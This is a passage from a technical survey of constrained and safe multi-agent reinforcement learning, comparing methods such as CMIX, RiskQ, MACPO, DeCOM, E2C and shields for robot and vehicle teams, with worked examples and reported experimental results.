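In the small game, a *blocker game*, agents try to reach the bottom row of a grid quickly while blockers move sideways to stop them. The peak constraint is that agents must never enter a trap. Each cell also has a cost, and the average cost per agent per step may not exceed 0.3. The best strategy that satisfies both constraints takes five steps.

In the routing task, 30 to 60 vehicles in three mobile network cells each choose between a direct link to the base station and a relay through a nearby vehicle. The team maximises a fairness-adjusted measure of total data rate. Each vehicle's delay must stay below a threshold, and the average delay may not exceed 60.

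Liu and colleagues compared CMIX with VDN, QMIX and independent Q-learning, all three trained without the constraints. They also built C-IQL, a version of independent Q-learning that handles constraints the same way CMIX does.

| | Traps | Average cost ≤ 0.3 | Delay of each vehicle | Average delay ≤ 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMIX-M | almost no violations | met | met | met |
| CMIX-S | almost no violations | slightly exceeded | met | met |
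| C-IQL | almost no violations | slightly exceeded | met | exceeded |
| VDN, QMIX and independent Q-learning | many violations | exceeded | exceeded | exceeded |

QMIX finished the blocker game in the fewest steps, and QMIX and VDN achieved the highest data rates. This is expected, since both methods ignore the limits. CMIX-S had a better data rate than CMIX-M but slightly breached the limit in the blocker game, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the limited range of functions a single mixer can represent.

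The failures of VDN and QMIX are therefore weak evidence of how either would perform with a penalty or a Lagrange multiplier. C-IQL is a more informative comparison, because its failure to meet the limit on average delay suggests that mixing helps a large team satisfy a shared limit. However, the experiments do not test whether maximising the smallest margin works better than penalising violations.

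The peak constraints are also relatively easy to decentralise, because a trap is dangerous whatever the other agents do, and each vehicle can observe the delays of its possible relays. Neither task has a peak constraint on joint actions, such as collision avoidance.

*DePAint* (Hassan, Wadith and colleagues, 2023) compares CMIX on a navigation task with the paper's own method, which trains agents without a central controller. The paper's method earned more reward with four and five agents. Only reward is reported for this comparison, so it does not show whether CMIX stayed within the constraints.

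### VDN with a limit on the probability of failure

*Learning Cooperative Oversubscription for Cloud by Chance-Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sheng, Wang and colleagues, 2022) combined VDN with a Lagrange multiplier. Cloud customers usually request more processor cores than they use, so a provider can reserve fewer cores than requested and fit more customers on each machine. If too many customers are busy at once, the machine becomes *hot* and may crash. In the experiments, a machine counted as hot when usage exceeded 60% of its capacity.

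Each agent represents one customer and chooses what share of its request to reserve, from 20% to 100%. The team's reward is the number of cores saved. The constraint is probabilistic: with probability at least $\alpha$, each machine must be hot for less than a share $\delta$ of the time steps. Sheng and colleagues turn this into an average constraint in two steps:

1. They replace the constraints on hundreds of machines with a single one, by counting the whole cluster as hot whenever any machine is.
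2. They apply Markov's inequality. If $X$ is the share of time steps at which the cluster is hot, then $\Pr(X \ge \delta) \le \mathbb{E}[X]/\delta$. Keeping $\mathbb{E}[X]$ below $(1-\alpha)\,\delta$ is therefore enough.

With $\alpha = 0.95$ and $\delta = 1/40$, the cluster may be hot at only one step in 800 on average. This can be far stricter than necessary. A cluster that is hot at exactly one step in 50 in every run satisfies the original constraint, but it is hot 16 times as often as the average limit allows.

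The multiplier then sets the penalty for hot time steps, and VDN learns from the penalized reward. The team value is the sum of a term for the cluster's state and the utilities of the customers currently making requests. Customers affect one another mostly through machines that are already loaded, which the cluster term can take into account, so a sum may be less restrictive here than in tasks where agents must coordinate simultaneous actions.

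Sheng and colleagues simulated an internal cloud with about a dozen customers, starting with either empty or occupied machines. They also ran simulations on Microsoft's public Azure data, with nine customers. Each cell gives the highest failure rate of any machine, followed by the percentage of requested cores saved.

| Permitted failure rate | Internal, empty | Internal, occupied | Azure |
|---|---|---|---|
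| 25% | 9.8 / 66.1 | 11.6 / 69.2 | 19.0 / 15.3 |
| 15% | 6.6 / 61.7 | 6.8 / 65.1 | 8.3 / 14.6 |
| 5% | 3.5 / 59.9 | 3.5 / 69.0 | 0.0 / 10.4 |

The average failure rate was below the permitted rate in every case, often well below, as the cautious bound would suggest. On initially empty machines, reserving a fixed 40% of every request saved 60.0% of cores but had a failure rate of 22.7%. The strictest version of the learned policy saved almost as much with a failure rate of 3.5%. A moving-average forecast had no failures but saved only 49.2%. None of the baselines was another multi-agent learner, so the results do not show how much VDN contributed. *COIN* (Wang, Das and colleagues, 2024), a later project by many of the same researchers, used imitation learning for this problem because reinforcement learning is difficult to deploy on real systems.

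### Limiting risk is not the same as satisfying a constraint

Another group of QMIX variants makes agents sensitive to *risk*, meaning how the return varies around its average. These variants learn a distribution of returns for each action and rank actions by a risk measure. The *value at risk* at level $\alpha$ is the $\alpha$ quantile of the return, so $\alpha = 0.05$ gives the 5th percentile. The *conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average of the worst $\alpha$ share of returns, and at $\alpha = 1$ it is the ordinary mean.

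In *RMIX* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2021), each agent has its own return distribution and chooses the action with the highest CVaR. A second network sets each agent's risk level as it acts. QMIX's monotonic mixer combines the agents' CVaR values for training, but Qiu and colleagues note that the result is not the CVaR of the team's return.

The difference matters because a team's risk is generally not the sum of its agents' risks. Suppose each of two robots can take a shortcut, which gives a reward of −10 with 4% probability and 0 otherwise, or a detour, which always gives −1. For one robot, the 5th percentile of reward is 0 for the shortcut and −1 for the detour. If both take the shortcut and their outcomes are independent, at least one gets −10 with 7.8% probability, so the 5th percentile of the team's total reward is −10. It is −2 if both take the detour and −1 if only one does. If each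 robot maximizes its own 5th percentile, both take the shortcut, which gives the team its lowest 5th percentile.

Shen, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *RiskQ*, extended IGM to this setting. Their *risk-sensitive IGM* property requires the actions that are best by each agent's own risk measure to form the joint action that is best by the team's. They proved that putting return distributions into a mixer that satisfies ordinary IGM does not guarantee this property, and that RMIX has it only when the agents are risk-neutral. Their method, RiskQ, writes every quantile $\omega$ of the team's return as a weighted sum of the agents' quantiles:

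$$\theta_{tot}(\omega) = \sum_i k_i\,\theta_i(\omega), \qquad k_i \ge 0$$

The agents can then maximise the sum by each maximising its own value at risk. The same holds for CVaR, which is an average of quantiles. But this form is as restrictive as VDN's. In the shortcut example, each robot should take the shortcut only if the other does not, and no weighted sum can represent that.

RiskQ did best in a two-agent game with a cliff to avoid and on several StarCraft maps. In a car-following game, it reached zero crashes sooner than the other methods, although avoiding crashes was not its explicit objective. It performed poorly when about half of its agents used a different risk measure.

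None of these methods sets a limit the team must meet. Suppose a warehouse plan earns 100 per shift, but only 50 in the 2% of shifts with a collision, while a slower plan always earns 80. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the faster plan has a CVaR of (0.02 × 50 + 0.08 × 100)/0.1 = 90, so a risk-averse team chooses it. If the permitted collision rate is 0.1%, the team's rate is 20 times the limit. The team chooses the slower plan only if $\alpha$ is below 0.05, and the designer would have to find this threshold by trial and error, as with a fixed penalty.

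Risk-sensitive agents can be optimistic as well as cautious. DRIMA, another risk-sensitive method, distinguishes environmental risk from the risk posed by teammates' behaviour. *Risk Sensitivity in Markov Games and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that DRIMA outperformed other methods in StarCraft when its agents were neutral about environmental risk and optimistic about their teammates.

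### A constraint on the worst cases

A designer can combine the two ideas by limiting the CVaR of a *cost*. If the average cost of the highest-cost 5% of runs is at most $d$, no more than 5% of runs can exceed $d$. Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) propose such a method, WCMASAC, in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Distributional Cost Critic and Maximum Entropy Optimization*, partly in response to CMIX. They object that CMIX has no theoretical safety guarantee and inherits the restrictive assumptions of value decomposition. Both criticisms are fair, but the paper also states that all of CMIX's agents satisfied the constraints in experiments, which overlooks the slight breach by CMIX-S.

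WCMASAC learns policies directly and updates the agents one after another, so it doesn't need to decompose the reward. Its theory does decompose the cost, assuming that costs satisfy risk-sensitive IGM and writing the quantiles of the joint cost as a weighted sum of the agents' quantiles, as RiskQ does for returns. Liu, Yuan and colleagues say that this suits most cooperative safety problems, but it excludes collisions like those in the earlier door game, which no sum of individual costs can represent. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover this kind of constraint, which is also a problem for VDN and QMIX.

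WCMASAC was tested on six tasks with speed limits, using four kinds of simulated robot, each controlled by two to six agents. It stayed within the cost limit on all six. A version that limited only the expected cost did too, but its costs were usually higher. The comparison did not include CMIX.

Other recent constrained methods also build on policy learning. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* cites CMIX and RMIX as related work but uses two policy-gradient methods, MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian, as its constrained baselines. *SafeDiSTL* (2026), which extends MAPPO, divides a shared cost among the agents to update their policies but adjusts the multiplier by comparing the team's total cost with the limit. In CMIX, each agent checks only its own share.

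## Constrained policy-gradient methods, which do not need a decomposed value

VDN and QMIX restrict the team value so that agents can find the best joint action by searching separately. Policy-gradient methods don't search for that joint action. Each agent has an *actor*, a network that outputs a probability for each action, or a distribution over continuous actions such as motor torques. During training, a *critic* estimates the team's expected return from the full state, and the algorithm makes actions more likely if they turned out better than the critic predicted. The critic can take any form, and the agents don't need it after training.

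Much of the research on safe teams concerns robots with continuous actions, so an agent cannot choose an action by comparing a short list of utilities. Yang and colleagues give this as a reason for not building DeCOM on VDN or QMIX. In *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation*, Gu, Kuba and colleagues (2021) also say it is unclear how to build safety constraints into methods like QMIX. They instead extend constrained policy optimisation, a single-agent method with theoretical guarantees.

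### Splitting an advantage between two agents

Recall that a joint action's advantage is its expected return minus that of the current policies, $V(s)$. Let $Q(s,a_1)$ be the expected return if agent 1 takes action $a_1$ and agent 2 follows its current policy. Then

$$A(s,a_1,a_2) = \underbrace{Q(s,a_1) - V(s)}_{A_1(s,\,a_1)} \;+\; \underbrace{Q(s,a_1,a_2) - Q(s,a_1)}_{A_2(s,\,a_1,\,a_2)}$$

The term $Q(s,a_1)$ cancels, so the equation holds for every possible team value. The *multi-agent advantage decomposition lemma* extends it to $N$ agents in any order:

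$$A(s,\mathbf{a}) = \sum_{j=1}^{N} A_j(s, a_1, \dots, a_{j-1}, a_j)$$

In the example of two robots that earn 1 for using different doors and −10 for colliding, the average payoff is −4.5 if both choose at random. Robot 1's advantage for going left is 0, because the average is still −4.5. If robot 1 goes left, robot 2's advantage is 5.5 for going right and −5.5 for going left. Unlike VDN's sum, the lemma's terms describe the payoffs exactly, because robot 2's term depends on what robot 1 does.

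Once deployed, robot 2 can't see robot 1's choice, so the lemma helps only with training. When both robots usually go left, updating them at the same time can make both switch to the right door and collide there. With *sequential updates*, robot 1 switches first. Robot 2 then evaluates its options against robot 1's new policy and keeps going left. The algorithm can reuse the same batch of experience for robot 2's update by weighting each step by robot 1's new probability of taking its action divided by the old probability.

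### MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian

Gu and colleagues combine sequential updates with constraints. The team shares a reward, but each agent $i$ has its own cost $c_i(s,a_i)$ and a limit on its expected discounted total. In the theoretical version of multi-agent constrained policy optimisation (MACPO), each iteration draws a random order for the agents. Each agent in turn chooses the policy that most improves its term in the lemma, subject to two restrictions:

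- The policy must stay within a *trust region*, a small neighbourhood of the agent's old policy. The advantages describe the old policies, so they become unreliable after a large change.
- An upper bound on each agent's new cost must stay within that agent's limit.

The bound on agent $i$'s cost is

$$V_c^i(\pi') \le V_c^i(\pi) + L_i(\pi'_i) + \nu_i \sum_{h} D(\pi_h, \pi'_h), \qquad \nu_i = \frac{4\gamma \max |A_c^i|}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

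The *cost surrogate* $L_i$ is the cost advantage of agent $i$'s new actions, summed over the states the old policies visit. $D$ is the largest Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence in any state between an agent's old and new action probabilities. The permitted steps can be tiny because $\nu_i$ can be large. For example, $\nu_i$ is 39,600 if $\gamma$ is 0.99 and the largest cost advantage is 1.

The theorem states that if the first joint policy meets every limit, all later ones do too, and the expected reward never falls. It assumes exact advantages and control of the KL divergence in every state.

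Even under these assumptions, the cost bound can fail. Suppose robot 1 is parked and incurs a cost of 1 whenever it stands in a puddle, and robot 2 can push it there. Robot 1's own actions make no difference, so its cost advantages are all zero, and so are $L_1$ and $\nu_1$. The bound then implies that robot 1's expected cost can't rise, even if robot 2 learns to push it into the puddle more often. The surrogate averages over the teammates' *old* policies, so it misses the direct effect of their new ones. Gu and colleagues recognise that agents can affect each other's later costs, giving the example of a car that runs a red light and creates hazards for the traffic around it, but their proof does not account for this effect.

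The version for neural networks makes further approximations. MACPO limits the average KL divergence over sampled states instead of the maximum. It treats reward and cost as linear near the current policy, solves the resulting small optimisation problem, and shortens the step until the sampled data satisfy the constraints. If no allowed step exists, it takes a step aimed only at reducing cost. The appendix of *SafeDiSTL* notes that these updates don't guarantee that every run satisfies the constraints, because of sampling error, local approximations and a limited step search.

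The simpler MAPPO-Lagrangian gives each cost a Lagrange multiplier and replaces the KL limit with *clipping*, which removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set ratio. Each agent's update starts the multipliers from zero and takes only five gradient steps, which Gu and colleagues acknowledge can be too few early in training.

### How the two methods have performed

Gu and colleagues built two benchmarks from existing robot simulators. In Safe Multi-Agent MuJoCo, each agent controls some of the joints of one simulated robot, which has to run without hitting obstacles such as walls. In Safe Multi-Agent Robosuite, agents jointly control robot arms that fit a peg into a hole. Over five training runs per task, MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian brought costs close to zero, even when they started from unsafe policies, while three unconstrained methods heavily violated the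 cost limits. MAPPO-Lagrangian generally earned more reward than MACPO, but neither earned more than HAPPO, an unconstrained method with sequential updates.

Later tests were less favourable, especially to MACPO. Li and Azizan (2024), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Convergence to Generalized Nash Equilibrium*, found that MACPO had difficulty eliminating violations even with their simplest robot. MAPPO-Lagrangian did well with that robot but broke the limits more often with two more complex ones. In the six speed-limit tasks used by Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), MACPO exceeded the limit in five, and MAPPO-Lagrangian occasionally exceeded it in three.

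The October 2026 experiments in *SafeDiSTL* test constraints on the whole team. In one task, three agents must push a package to a goal without letting it touch an obstacle. The table gives the percentage of test runs, averaged over six training runs.

| | Reached the goal | No contact | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO (no constraint) | 75.7 | 10.4 | 8.8 |
| MACPO | 0.0 | 9.1 | 0.0 |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 33.9 | 33.4 | 7.0 |
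| SafeDiSTL | 42.2 | 82.0 | 35.6 |

MAPPO-Lagrangian avoided contact three times as often as MAPPO, but it reached the goal so much less often that its rate of safe deliveries was slightly lower. SafeDiSTL uses a differentiable simulator to compute how strongly each agent's action affected the safety margin, and divides the penalty among the agents accordingly. It also penalizes only violations worse than any earlier one in the same run, whereas the baselines apply penalties at every step, so its lead reflects both changes. With three obstacles, SafeDiSTL's rate of safe deliveries fell to 3.5%, compared with 2.2% for MAPPO-Lagrangian.

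In a traffic task that limits the number of vehicles in a central zone, SafeDiSTL, MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian all cut violations to a similar level. SafeDiSTL kept 71.4% of MAPPO's completed trips, while the older MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian kept 47.6% and 42.5%. *Co2PO* (2026) also treats many safety failures as coordination failures, and gives agents extra coordination signals when the risk from their interaction is high.

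### DeCOM: one policy for reward and a correction for the limits

DeCOM splits each agent's policy into two networks. The *base policy* $f_i$ proposes an action $b_i$ from the agent's observation $o_i$, and the agent sends this proposal to its neighbours. The *perturbation policy* $g_i$ then computes a correction from the agent's observation and all the proposals it knows about:

$$a_i = b_i + \kappa\, g_i(o_i, b_i, \mathbf{b}_{\text{neighbours}})$$

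The constant $\kappa$ sets the size of the correction. Training adjusts the base policies to raise the team's reward, then adjusts the perturbation policies several times, each time reducing the square of the largest constraint violation. Yang and colleagues proved that the split doesn't exclude the best policy and that the violation approaches its minimum for a fixed base policy. But the base policy keeps changing, and a neural network can get stuck before reaching that minimum.

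DeCOM was tested in four environments. In one, agents had to avoid three unsafe regions, with limits of 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 on the time spent in them. DeCOM kept these times to 0.43, 0.45 and 0.64. A version without communication also met the limits and earned more reward, probably because an agent can see an unsafe region for itself. No method met the limits in two other environments, one of which required agents to travel equal distances.

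The largest test simulated 500 ride-hailing vehicles in Chengdu. The gap between supply and demand could not exceed 90, and a measure of unfairness between drivers' incomes could not exceed 60. DeCOM had the highest revenue, the smallest gap (89.11) and the least unfairness (62.99). Yang and colleagues state that it satisfied both constraints, but 62.99 is above the limit of 60.

The Lagrangian baseline that DeCOM is compared with is weak. It averaged higher than the *unconstrained* method on every cost in all four environments, which suggests that the multiplier wasn't working properly. DeCOM's lead over this baseline therefore doesn't show that splitting the policy is better than penalizing violations.

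### E2C: one limit for the team

MACPO's individual costs don't suit a collision that makes the whole team fail. E2C (entropic exploration for constrained multi-agent reinforcement learning) gives the team one cost $c(s,\mathbf{a})$, one limit and one multiplier. Aydeniz and colleagues extend MACPO's bound to this case and describe the result as a bound on policy improvement, although it limits how much the team's *cost* can rise:

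$$V_c(\pi') \le V_c(\pi) + L_i(\pi'_i) + \nu \sum_h D(\pi_h, \pi'_h)$$

The surrogate still changes only one agent's policy, so the bound can fail when several agents change together. Suppose two robots are waiting at a crossing in a task that lasts a single step, and a collision has a cost of 1. Because there are no later steps, $\gamma$ and $\nu$ are both 0. If only one robot goes, the cost is 0, so $L_i$ is 0 for either robot and the upper bound on the new cost is 0. But if both learn to go, they collide and the cost is 1.

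Applying the decomposition lemma to the cost fixes this problem and the one in MACPO's bound. The single surrogate becomes a sum with one term per agent, each computed using the *new* policies of the agents before it. At the crossing, robot 1 contributes 0 and robot 2 contributes 1, so the sum equals the actual increase in cost.

Policy-gradient methods often encourage exploration with a bonus for *policy entropy*, which rewards random actions. E2C instead rewards agents for reaching unfamiliar observations, which it identifies by counting similar observations or measuring the distance to the nearest ones. In a task with six rovers and a strict collision limit, a team with the entropy bonus performed worst, and its multipliers kept growing because it never met the limit.

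In the rover tasks, E2C earned about as much reward as unconstrained MAPPO with half the constraint cost. The case for a *team* limit is less clear outside the larger rover teams. *Safe Entropic Agents under Team Constraints* (Aydeniz, Marchesini and colleagues, 2025) reports that it did better in only one of two smaller collision-avoidance games. Estimating the team cost during training also requires every agent's observations and actions, so the input grows with the team.

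### Limits that hold in every state

MACPO, DeCOM and E2C all enforce average constraints. Li and Azizan instead require safety in every state the team visits. A state $s$ is safe when $h(s) \ge 0$. Checking only the current state is not enough, because a robot that is 1 metre from a rack and needs 1.5 metres to stop is still safe but can't stay safe. A *controlled invariant set* contains only safe states from which some policy can keep the team inside the set forever.

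To find such a set, Li and Azizan give each agent a safety policy that ignores reward. The safety value of a state is the lowest discounted value of $h$ along the path that follows, and it satisfies

$$V_h(s) = \gamma_h \min\{h(s),\; V_h(s')\}$$

Here $s'$ is the next state under the safety policies and $\gamma_h$ is a discount factor. The states with $V_h(s) \ge 0$ form a controlled invariant set. The agents improve their safety policies one at a time, so four agents with five actions each compare 20 options per state instead of 625.

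Each agent also has a task policy. Inside the set, the agents take turns choosing actions. Given its teammates' current choices, each agent picks the action with the highest expected reward among those that keep the next state in the set. Outside the set, the agents copy their safety policies. Li and Azizan proved that this process converges to a *generalised Nash equilibrium*, in which no agent can increase the team's reward by changing only its own policy while keeping the state in the set.

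Such an equilibrium can be much worse than the best safe outcome. In the earlier example, two robots that chose their doors in sequence earned 4, although swapping doors would have earned 7. Their choice is an equilibrium because neither robot can switch doors alone without causing a collision. The safety policies can also settle on a poor equilibrium, so the set they find may leave out states that a better-coordinated team could handle.

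The proof assumes that the team observes the full state, moves deterministically and has exact values. The practical algorithm, multi-agent dual actor-critic (MADAC), learns the safety values with neural networks. It can't list the safe actions in a continuous space, so it uses Lagrange multipliers to discourage unsafe ones, and the guarantee no longer applies. In six simulated robot tasks, MADAC earned more reward than MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian, with equal or fewer violations.

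### What a team gives up by leaving value decomposition

Value decomposition methods can learn from old experience because a Q-learning target doesn't depend on which policy collected the data. *Coordination Matters* (2026) classifies VDN, QMIX and QTRAN as off-policy, and MAA2C, an actor-critic method, as on-policy. MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian need data from their current policies, which is a drawback when every trial carries a risk. But other policy-based methods, such as MADAC and WCMASAC, train from replay buffers.

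VDN and QMIX are also simple to run when the agents choose from a short list of discrete actions. MACPO's actors are nearly as simple to run, but DeCOM's agents must exchange proposals at every step.

An average energy limit may require an agent to choose randomly between actions, which an actor that outputs probabilities can do but a greedy VDN or QMIX agent can't. The actors still randomise independently, so the duality gap remains. Randomness is a drawback when a limit applies at every step, because even a rarely chosen unsafe action will eventually occur.

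On tasks without constraints, *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2025) found that QMIX and QPLEX tended to converge to poor policies as teams grew, and did much worse than actor-critic methods on several tasks. Tuning changed similar rankings of algorithms on StarCraft, so these results may not hold for every setup.

The choice is harder to judge when there are constraints, because the main experiments with MACPO, DeCOM, E2C, MADAC and SafeDiSTL compare them with other policy-based methods, not with CMIX or with VDN and a multiplier. Many of these tasks also use continuous torques or forces, which standard QMIX can't handle. A fair test would need discrete actions, a shared limit and equal tuning for both families.

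## Shields that block unsafe joint actions

With CMIX, Lagrange multipliers and constrained policy gradients, agents learn from the costs they incur, so they usually break the limit while they train. A shield removes unsafe actions before the agents can take them. If the written rule is right and the model of the environment is accurate, even untrained agents that choose at random obey the rule.

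### From a written rule to a filter

Most shields enforce a rule written in *linear temporal logic* (LTL), which describes sequences of time steps and uses the operator $\mathsf{G}$ for "always". Shields handle *safety* rules, which require that something bad never happens. Any breach of such a rule occurs at a definite time step, so a shield can prevent it.

ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, extended shields from one agent to teams. Their running example has two robots in a row of six cells. Each robot can move left, move right or stay. If $d$ is robot 1's position minus robot 2's, the rule against collisions is

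$$\mathsf{G}\,\neg\big(d = 0 \;\vee\; (d = -1 \wedge \mathbf{a} \in B) \;\vee\; (d = 1 \wedge \mathbf{a} \in B')\big)$$

The robots must never be in the same cell. When robot 1 is directly to the left of robot 2, they must also avoid the joint actions in $B$, which are (stay, left), (right, left) and (right, stay). The set $B'$ is the mirror image. To build the shield, a synthesis program takes four steps:

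1. It converts the rule into an automaton, which needs only two states, "no breach" and "breach".
2. It takes a second automaton, written by the designer, that models how $d$ changes with each joint action. This model can leave out rewards and goals.
3. It combines the two into a game in which the environment chooses what the robots observe and the team replies with a joint action. The team loses if it reaches a breach.
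4. Starting from all states without a breach, it deletes every state from which no joint action is certain to lead to a remaining state, and repeats this until nothing changes. The states left over form the *winning region*.

The shield permits a joint action only if that action is certain to keep the team in the winning region. The winning region is a controlled invariant set, like the one in Li and Azizan's method. The region excludes states in which a robot is already moving too fast to stop, so the shield makes the robot brake earlier.

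Now suppose robot 1 is in cell 3 and robot 2 is in cell 4, so $d = -1$. The shield permits six of the nine joint actions:

| | Robot 2: left | Robot 2: stay | Robot 2: right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Robot 1: left** | permitted | permitted | permitted |
| **Robot 1: stay** | blocked | permitted | permitted |
| **Robot 1: right** | blocked | blocked | permitted |

The robots propose (stay, left), which would put both in cell 3. The shield sends (stay, stay) to the environment instead and gives robot 2 a penalty of 1. It changes as few robots' actions as possible, but sometimes more than one correction does this. Here, (left, left) also changes only one action.

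A *post-posed* shield corrects actions after the agents choose them, while a *pre-posed* shield gives the agents a list of permitted actions before they choose.

### Masking actions in VDN and QMIX

Value decomposition works most naturally with a pre-posed shield that gives each agent its own *mask*, a set $C_i(h_i)$ of permitted actions. The agent then takes the permitted action with the highest utility:

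$$a_i = \arg\max_{b \in C_i(h_i)} Q_i(h_i, b)$$

Random exploration has to draw from the same set, and so does the training target. For QMIX, the target becomes

$$y = r + \gamma\, Q_{tot}^{-}(\mathbf{h}', \mathbf{a}^*, s'), \qquad a_i^* = \arg\max_{b \in C_i(h_i')} Q_i^{-}(h_i', b)$$

VDN uses the same rule with a sum as the mixer. Suppose robot 1's utilities at the next step are 5 for entering an occupied aisle and 2 for waiting, and robot 2's best permitted action has utility 3. With no immediate reward and $\gamma = 0.9$, VDN's target is 0.9 × (2 + 3) = 4.5. Without the mask, it would be 0.9 × (5 + 3) = 7.2. Because the shield always blocks robot 1 from entering the aisle, no experience would correct the 5, and the error would spread to earlier steps. If the shield has memory, the replay buffer should store the masks along with the observations.

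Masking finds the best permitted joint action if the permitted joint actions form a product set and the team value is monotonic, as proved in an earlier section. The six permitted joint actions in the corridor do not form a product set, because robot 2 may go left only if robot 1 does. The largest product set among them lets robot 1 go left or stay and robot 2 stay or go right. This keeps four of the six, but the robots can no longer both go left or both go right.

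A central post-posed shield would keep all six safe joint actions available. But it may block VDN's greedy joint action, and the replacement it picks may not be the best of the six. The shield also has to receive both robots' choices before either robot moves.

### Central and factored shields

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues first tested whether a penalty alone could prevent collisions. Raising the penalty in independent Q-learning did not reliably eliminate them, and on two of four maps the agents stopped pursuing their targets. They then added shields to CQ-learning, a method in which agents mostly learn separately and consider each other only where conflicts arise. The table gives results for teams of two.

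| Map | Collisions without a shield | Reward without a shield | Reward with a central shield | Reward with factored shields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 0.4 | 89.5 | 93.9 | 93.7 |
| Pentagon | 0.2 | 89.0 | 88.4 | 84.9 |
| MIT | 0.9 | 30.4 | 73.9 | 38.0 |
| SUNY | 0.3 | 84.8 | 88.4 | 83.8 |

Both kinds of shield eliminated collisions. The central shield raised the reward on three maps, probably because it kept the agents from exploring bad actions. But synthesis failed on these maps with more than two agents.

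*Factored shields* divide the map into blocks of 3 × 3 cells, and each shield checks whichever agents are in its block. An agent can cross a border only if the shields on both sides allow it; otherwise it stays put. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues used this design with four agents in two navigation tasks. Across 20,000 training episodes, the shields reduced collisions from about 207 to zero in one task and from about 14,419 to zero in the other, although the unshielded agents earned more reward in the second. The designers divided the maps by hand.

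Agents can lose time waiting at borders. In *Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Xiao, Lyu and Dolan (2023) instead build shields around the agents, merging the shields when agents come close and splitting them when agents move apart. With known dynamics, shielded teams of 4, 8 and 12 agents had no collisions in testing. In one task with 12 agents, the shielded team averaged a reward of −129, while a team that only received penalties averaged −141 and had 38 collisions.

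These shields look only $k$ steps ahead. Xiao and colleagues claim safety at every step, but a robot that needs more than $k$ steps to stop could already be unable to avoid an unsafe state when the shield next recomputes. Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024) make a similar objection in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*.

### Splitting a central shield into local ones

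Central, factored and dynamic shields all need to know what several agents intend to do. *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2022) removes this requirement by converting a central shield into one shield per agent. This works only if the masks form a product set of safe joint actions and each agent can work out the shield's next state without seeing what its teammates did.

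For each state, the algorithm starts with one safe joint action and then tries to add individual actions one at a time. It accepts an action only if every combination this makes possible is safe and leaves the next shield state identifiable. In the corridor, starting from (stay, stay), it proceeds as follows:

- Robot 1 may also go left, because (left, stay) is safe.
- Robot 1 may not go right, because (right, stay) is a collision.
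- Robot 2 may not go left, because (stay, left) is a collision.
- Robot 2 may also go right, because (stay, right) and (left, right) are both safe.

The result is the product set of four joint actions described above. If the algorithm starts from (right, right) instead, robot 1 may take any action and robot 2 must go right. This set has only three joint actions, but it includes both robots going right. Because the starting point is arbitrary, the algorithm can discard the most valuable joint action without evaluating its reward.

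In the grid tests, the central shield permitted an average of 23.30 of 25 joint actions per shield state, and the decentralised version permitted 22.07. This small average difference is partly misleading because the local shields are stricter mainly when the agents are close together. The table gives average returns for two agents on some of the tasks.

| Task | Central shield | Local shields | No shield | Violations without a shield, per 100 episodes |
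|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISR, fixed start | 90.4 | 89.9 | 90.0 | 12.3 |
| Pentagon, fixed start | 89.0 | 82.0 | 89.7 | 4.8 |
| Pentagon, random start | 88.4 | 80.3 | 89.1 | 0.9 |
| SUNY, random start | 78.1 | 73.1 | 77.3 | 0.4 |
| Particles with momentum, hidden velocity, random start | 70.8 | 80.5 | 33.2 | 115.7 |

Agents committed no violations with either kind of shield. Melcer and colleagues conclude that neither kind consistently led to higher reward, although agents with local shields earned less in six of the eight grid tests. In the particle task, the shields inferred the agents' velocity from changes in their relative position, which the unshielded agents couldn't do because they had no memory.

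The method requires every agent to observe the same safety information, such as the agents' relative positions. A robot that cannot see its teammate around a corner does not meet this requirement.

### Shields learned from violations

In *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the same three researchers, Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, remove the need for a model and a written rule. They adapt the idea behind IGM, under which the agents' separately best actions are jointly best, into an *individual-global-safe* principle, under which separately permitted actions are jointly safe.

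Each agent has a safety score $F_i(s, a_i)$ between 0 and 1, and may take any action that scores above 0.5. A joint score combines them:

$$F(s,\mathbf{a}) = \max\Big\{D(s,\mathbf{a}),\; \min_i F_i(s,a_i)\Big\}$$

Training pushes $F$ towards 1 for safe joint actions and close to 0 for unsafe ones. Since $F$ can't be lower than the smallest individual score, a low $F$ means at least one agent's score is low, and that agent's mask blocks the joint action. Each agent's scores are scaled so its best action always scores 1, which prevents an empty mask.

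The unrestricted function $D$ handles safe joint actions that the masks exclude. In the earlier example of two robots that must use different doors, the masks might let robot 1 go only left and robot 2 only right. The opposite assignment is equally safe, but its smallest individual score is close to 0. Setting $D$ to 1 for that assignment lets $F$ fit the data without loosening the masks.

In tests with two agents in a grid and a kitchen game based on *Overcooked*, unsafe actions fell to zero per episode during training. In the kitchen, the shielded agents earned almost as much as unshielded ones, while agents trained with a large penalty failed to learn a useful policy. In the grid, agents without a shield initially learned to collide immediately, because a collision ended the episode and so stopped the small penalty for each step. The shield prevented these collisions, and the shielded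 agents went on to earn more.

These experiments used MAPPO, and masking caused a numerical problem. MAPPO sometimes made an action about $10^{200}$ times as likely as the next most likely one before the shield learned that the action was unsafe. Melcer and colleagues expect Q-learning to avoid this problem because it trains each value towards a specific target. That makes learned masks promising for VDN and QMIX, but the experiments tested neither.

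A learned shield can't guarantee safety in advance, because the agents have to commit violations to train it. It also requires full observability and at least one safe joint action in every state. Many tasks with momentum don't meet the second requirement.

### Shields that rely on promises from teammates

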